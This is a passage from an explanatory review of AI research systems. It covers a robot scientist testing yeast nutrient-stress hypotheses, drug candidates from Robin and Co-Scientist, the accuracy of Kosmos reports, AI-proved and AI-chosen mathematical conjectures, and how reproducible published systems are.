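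4. Language-model agents design a test, such as adding arginine to yeast under lithium stress, and laboratory machines carry it out.

People prepared solutions, moved some plates and files between machines, and reviewed the experiments for safety. The system reported on nine hypotheses:

| Added nutrient | Stress | Predicted effect on resistance | Observed effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arginine | Caffeine | Lower | Lower |
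| Glutamate | Spermine | Lower | Lower |
| Glutamate | Formic acid | Lower | Higher |
| Glutamine | Acetic acid | Higher | Lower |
| Lysine | Concentrated sugar | Lower | Higher |
| Arginine | Lithium | Higher | No clear effect |
| Proline | Lactic acid | Higher | No clear effect |
| Aminoadipate | Formic acid | Higher | Higher |
| Proline | Formic acid | Lower | No clear effect |

(For glutamate and formic acid, Brunnsåker and colleagues give opposite signs in their text and their summary table. The result contradicts the prediction either way.)

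The prediction held in three of the nine cases. Six cases showed a clear effect, and the system predicted the direction correctly in half of them, as expected by chance. Nine tests are too few to show that the predictions are no better than chance, but the results give no evidence that they are better. The system did find interactions that nobody had reported before, including some that contradicted its predictions.

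Each hypothesis also predicted that adding the nutrient would raise its level inside the cells. Both predictions held only for arginine and caffeine. For that pair, each extra millimole per litre of arginine cut growth by 19% more than the separate effects of the two substances would explain, and the control amino acid had a smaller effect. Glutamate made yeast more sensitive to spermine but did not clearly build up in the cells, so some other substance may be responsible.

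The aminoadipate hypothesis is the most interesting here because it came from the system's own measurements. After the glutamate prediction failed, a regression on the data from formic acid experiments ranked the substances most closely linked to growth. The system then tested the highest-ranked one that the laboratory had in stock, so the choice depended partly on availability. Aminoadipate partly rescued the cells, by about 7% per unit. But both substances are very toxic on their own, and cells that hardly grow can't grow much less, which could make the combined harm look smaller than expected.

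Stored data were enough to test the last hypothesis, because proline had already served as the control in the aminoadipate test. The data showed no loss of resistance.

King told Wik that human scientists remain essential for "defining research priorities". In this study, people also limited the tests to questions about whether a nutrient changes the effect of a stress. The language models struggled with more complicated hypotheses and sometimes got the direction of an effect wrong.

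### Robin's and Co-Scientist's drug candidates

Robin, a system from the research organisation FutureHouse, had more freedom in how it approached its question, though people chose the disease, dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system read the literature and proposed making cells at the back of the eye better at clearing away debris. The team tested ten molecules that Robin suggested, and one, Y-27632, improved the cells' ability to clear debris.

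Robin then proposed an experiment to find out why, which showed that Y-27632 increased the activity of a gene that helps the cells get rid of fats. In a second round, Robin used the data from the first to suggest more drugs. The best was ripasudil, which doctors already use for glaucoma. The developers ran all the physical experiments, while Robin chose them and analysed the data.

These experiments support the claim that ripasudil makes cultured eye cells clear more debris, but they don't test whether clearing more debris would slow the disease. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release about the journal papers on Robin and Co-Scientist, both teams' treatments would still need further preclinical testing and clinical trials.

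Co-Scientist's main test concerned acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. Gottweis and colleagues had it search 2,300 approved drugs for new uses against cancer. Oncologists picked five of its 30 top-ranked candidates for this leukaemia to test in the laboratory. Three slowed the growth of leukaemia cells. An earlier trial of one of these, binimetinib, had found limited benefit in heavily treated patients with the disease.

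The team then set the harder task of proposing drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against this cancer. Experts picked three of the suggestions, and one, KIRA6, worked. The table gives the concentration that halved each cell type's growth, so a lower figure means a stronger effect.

| Cells | KIRA6 needed (nanomolar) |
|---|---|
| KG-1a leukaemia | 10 |
| NOMO-1 leukaemia | 144 |
| TK6, non-leukaemia control | 180 |
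| HL-60 leukaemia | 870 |
| MOLM-13 leukaemia | 1,750 |

Gottweis and colleagues emphasise that the control cells needed 18 times as much KIRA6 as the KG-1a leukaemia cells. A useful drug should harm cancer cells at doses that spare healthy ones, and KIRA6 did this clearly only in KG-1a, one of the four leukaemia lines tested. Two of the others needed about five and ten times as much of the drug as the control cells. The two rejected drugs had little effect on MOLM-13, but KIRA6 was also weakest on that line, so that result alone is a poor reason to dismiss them.

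Success rates of three in five and one in three are hard to interpret without a comparison. Many cancer drugs slow the growth of cancer cells in a dish, and the experts' selection also contributed to the results. A fairer test would include drugs that the same oncologists had picked without the system.

Co-Scientist's other laboratory result concerns liver fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue. Experts selected three of its proposed targets, and drugs aimed at two of them reduced scarring in miniature livers grown from human cells. The study, *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, reports that the system also guided the steps of the experiments. One of the effective drugs, vorinostat, is already approved to treat cancer.

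Co-Scientist's match with an unpublished finding about bacteria, described earlier, is a different kind of confirmation, because nobody could have designed the experiments behind that finding to favour Co-Scientist's answer.

According to Clinlabint, a trade publication for clinical laboratories, a scientist named Elemento argued in a commentary that the confirmed hypotheses of both systems mostly recombine known facts, such as how a drug works, and don't reveal entirely new biology. That is fair, but people chose the task of finding new uses for old drugs, which always means recombining known facts. Both systems also ran on older models, such as Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7, so their success rates are a poor guide to what current models can do.

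### How much of a Kosmos report is right?

Mitchener and colleagues had experts try to reproduce each of 102 statements from three Kosmos reports, without access to the system's code or citations. The counts below follow from the published percentages.

| Kind of statement | Confirmed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Results of data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Facts from the literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
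| Interpretations that combine the two | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

A typical finding in a Kosmos report rests on about 25 statements, so at this error rate around five of them would be wrong. The interpretations, which usually matter most to a reader, were the least reliable. Mitchener and colleagues suggest that Kosmos tends to confuse statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones. The sample included only 19 interpretations, so the true share of correct ones could be anywhere from about a third to four-fifths.

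The team also presents seven discoveries by Kosmos, three of which human researchers had already made from the same data. In the study of cooled mouse brains, Kosmos's estimates for the 15 most affected substances matched the researchers' almost perfectly, as expected when two analyses use the same measurements. The match confirms Kosmos's calculations and its choice of what to focus on, but it adds no new evidence about the biology.

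The four new contributions vary in how well other evidence supports them. In one, Kosmos estimated when a group of proteins starts to decline in neurons affected by Alzheimer's disease. The team found a similar decline in gene activity in a second dataset, but that dataset doesn't confirm the timing, which was the new part of the finding. In another, people told Kosmos which statistical tools to use to find proteins that affect scarring of the heart. Its list shared 31 of 32 proteins with the human analysis. The detailed mechanism Kosmos then proposed for the top protein relied on a binding site missing from current databases.

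The best-supported discovery concerns neurons that die early in Alzheimer's disease. Kosmos analyzed data on gene activity in mice of different ages and found that these neurons made less of the proteins that keep a certain fat on the inner side of the cell's membrane in older mice. When this fat appears on the outside, the brain's immune cells treat it as a signal to eat the cell. Kosmos suggested that this is why the neurons die.

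Mitchener and colleagues found the same decline in another group's mouse data, though it was smaller. They also found a similar trend in people at an early stage of the disease, in the region the disease affects first but not in one it reaches later. Held-out data from other laboratories is a real test of the decline, but all of this evidence concerns gene activity. Nobody has yet shown that the fat is exposed or that immune cells eat these neurons because of it.

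Several of the scientists whose data Kosmos used also co-wrote the paper, so the people who confirmed the findings were part of the project. They confirmed Kosmos's answers but not that its questions were worth asking. Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that their accuracy figures don't show whether Kosmos chose the analyses most likely to lead somewhere interesting. Separate runs may not reach the same discoveries, and a run's direction is sensitive to how people word the objective.

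### Proving a conjecture and choosing one

Checks like these are slow and expensive, and a single experiment rarely settles a question. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts biomedicine with mathematics, where a computer can often check a candidate answer immediately and at almost no cost. There, a system can generate huge numbers of candidates and keep the ones that pass.

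AI systems have used this advantage to answer famous questions. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, and Lean checked the proof. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recounts that earlier in the year another OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős posed in 1946 about distances between points in a plane. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) reports that researchers at the company Axiom also supply the problem, in ordinary language, and the system translates it into Lean and looks for a proof.

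Lean can check whether a proof is correct, but not whether the theorem was worth proving. In these cases, mathematicians had already judged the theorems important, often decades earlier. A system could be excellent at proving theorems without being able to tell which ones matter.

Systems can pose and prove their own conjectures if it doesn't matter which ones they choose. Ding and colleagues cite work by Dong and Ma (2025), in which a model invents statements and tries to prove them while a proof checker checks the attempts. The statements mainly serve as training material for the model.

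Whether a system has found important conjectures is harder to check. In *LLM Framework for Discovering Major Mathematical Conjectures*, Wong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tried to generate problems that could reorganise a whole research area. They tested 20 candidates in Lean, and all 20 passed three tests: Lean accepted the statement as well formed, a search of its library did not immediately settle it, and an automatic tool could not prove it.

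A false and uninteresting statement can pass all three tests. For example, "Every odd number greater than 1 is prime" is well formed, is not in any library of theorems, and cannot be proved because 9 is a counterexample. The tests screen out nonsense and trivial truths, but they provide no evidence that a conjecture is true or important.

Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MECA*, require more support for each conjecture. MECA is a system of agents that develops a statement together with partial arguments for or against it. For each argument, it records what the argument assumes, what it establishes, and what gap remains. One of the team's examples compares two versions of an optimisation step that start from the same point *x* and end at *a* and *b*. The argument shows that

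distance(*a*, *b*) ≤ (ε / μ) · distance(*b*, *x*)

where ε limits how much the curvature of the two versions can differ and μ is the least curvature of the first. If ε is 0.1, μ is 2 and the second step has length 1, the end points are at most 0.05 apart. The argument works only if both end points stay inside the region where the curvature limits hold, so MECA records that condition as the gap. Another argument may then fill it.

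If the arguments seem to settle the whole statement, MECA removes it from the list of open problems and sends it for separate verification. The list therefore contains only problems the system could not solve. Long and colleagues produced 100 of them from published papers and existing open problems, and report that they remain challenging for current automated provers. However, hard problems can be uninteresting, and their value is harder to test than their difficulty.

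The closest case to a system proving its own worthwhile conjecture comes from particle physics. In a round-up of research from February, Anthropic (2026) describes how OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro simplified a set of complicated expressions, noticed a pattern in the first few cases, and conjectured a formula for every case. Another version of GPT-5.2 then derived the same formula independently and proved it after about 12 hours. The researchers had not found the formula themselves, but they identified the problem, set up the framework, and checked the result. The model chose the conjecture but not the subject, much as Fujimura's agent chose its questions within an area set by a person.

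### What outsiders can check

Outside confirmation also depends on what developers publish. Ding and colleagues examined 24 working systems from a search that ran to June 2026, mostly ones that do research on AI:

| What the developers published or reported | Systems |
|---|---|
| Code | 20 of 24 (83%) |
| Prompts | 17 of 24 (71%) |
| How they selected the results | 16 of 24 (67%) |
| Random seeds or logs of the runs | 9 of 24 (38%) |
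| Any method for checking novelty | 9 of 24 (38%) |

Seeds fix the random choices in a program. Without seeds or logs, other researchers can rerun the code but may get a different result and be unable to tell why. Ding and colleagues did not try to run the published code, so the share of systems whose results outsiders could reproduce may be lower than 38%.

They also looked for systems that use an outside check to decide what to investigate next. Nine systems feed their results back into their next step. In seven of them, including The AI Scientist, the feedback is an internal score or something similar, and the published material on an eighth doesn't show how its feedback works. Only the ninth, CAMEO, a 2020 materials-science system that predates agents built on language models, used physical measurements to choose its next experiment. ChatBattery, a newer system, came close, but a laboratory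 made the material it proposed only after the search had ended, to confirm the final candidate.

Some of these labels are uncertain. A second person classified ten of the systems without seeing the first person's answers. The two agreed on 90% of the labels for published materials, 60% for novelty checks and for the selection of results, and 50% for how autonomous a system is. Some of the disagreement is probably because the second person read only the abstracts. The figures for published code are therefore fairly reliable, but the finding about feedback depends partly on the autonomy label, which is the least reliable.

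That finding also covers only the sampled systems, which do not include Robin or the Chalmers system. Both appear to meet the survey's standard. Measurements from the formic acid experiments led the Chalmers system to test aminoadipate, and results from Robin's first ten molecules shaped its second set of drugs, which included ripasudil.
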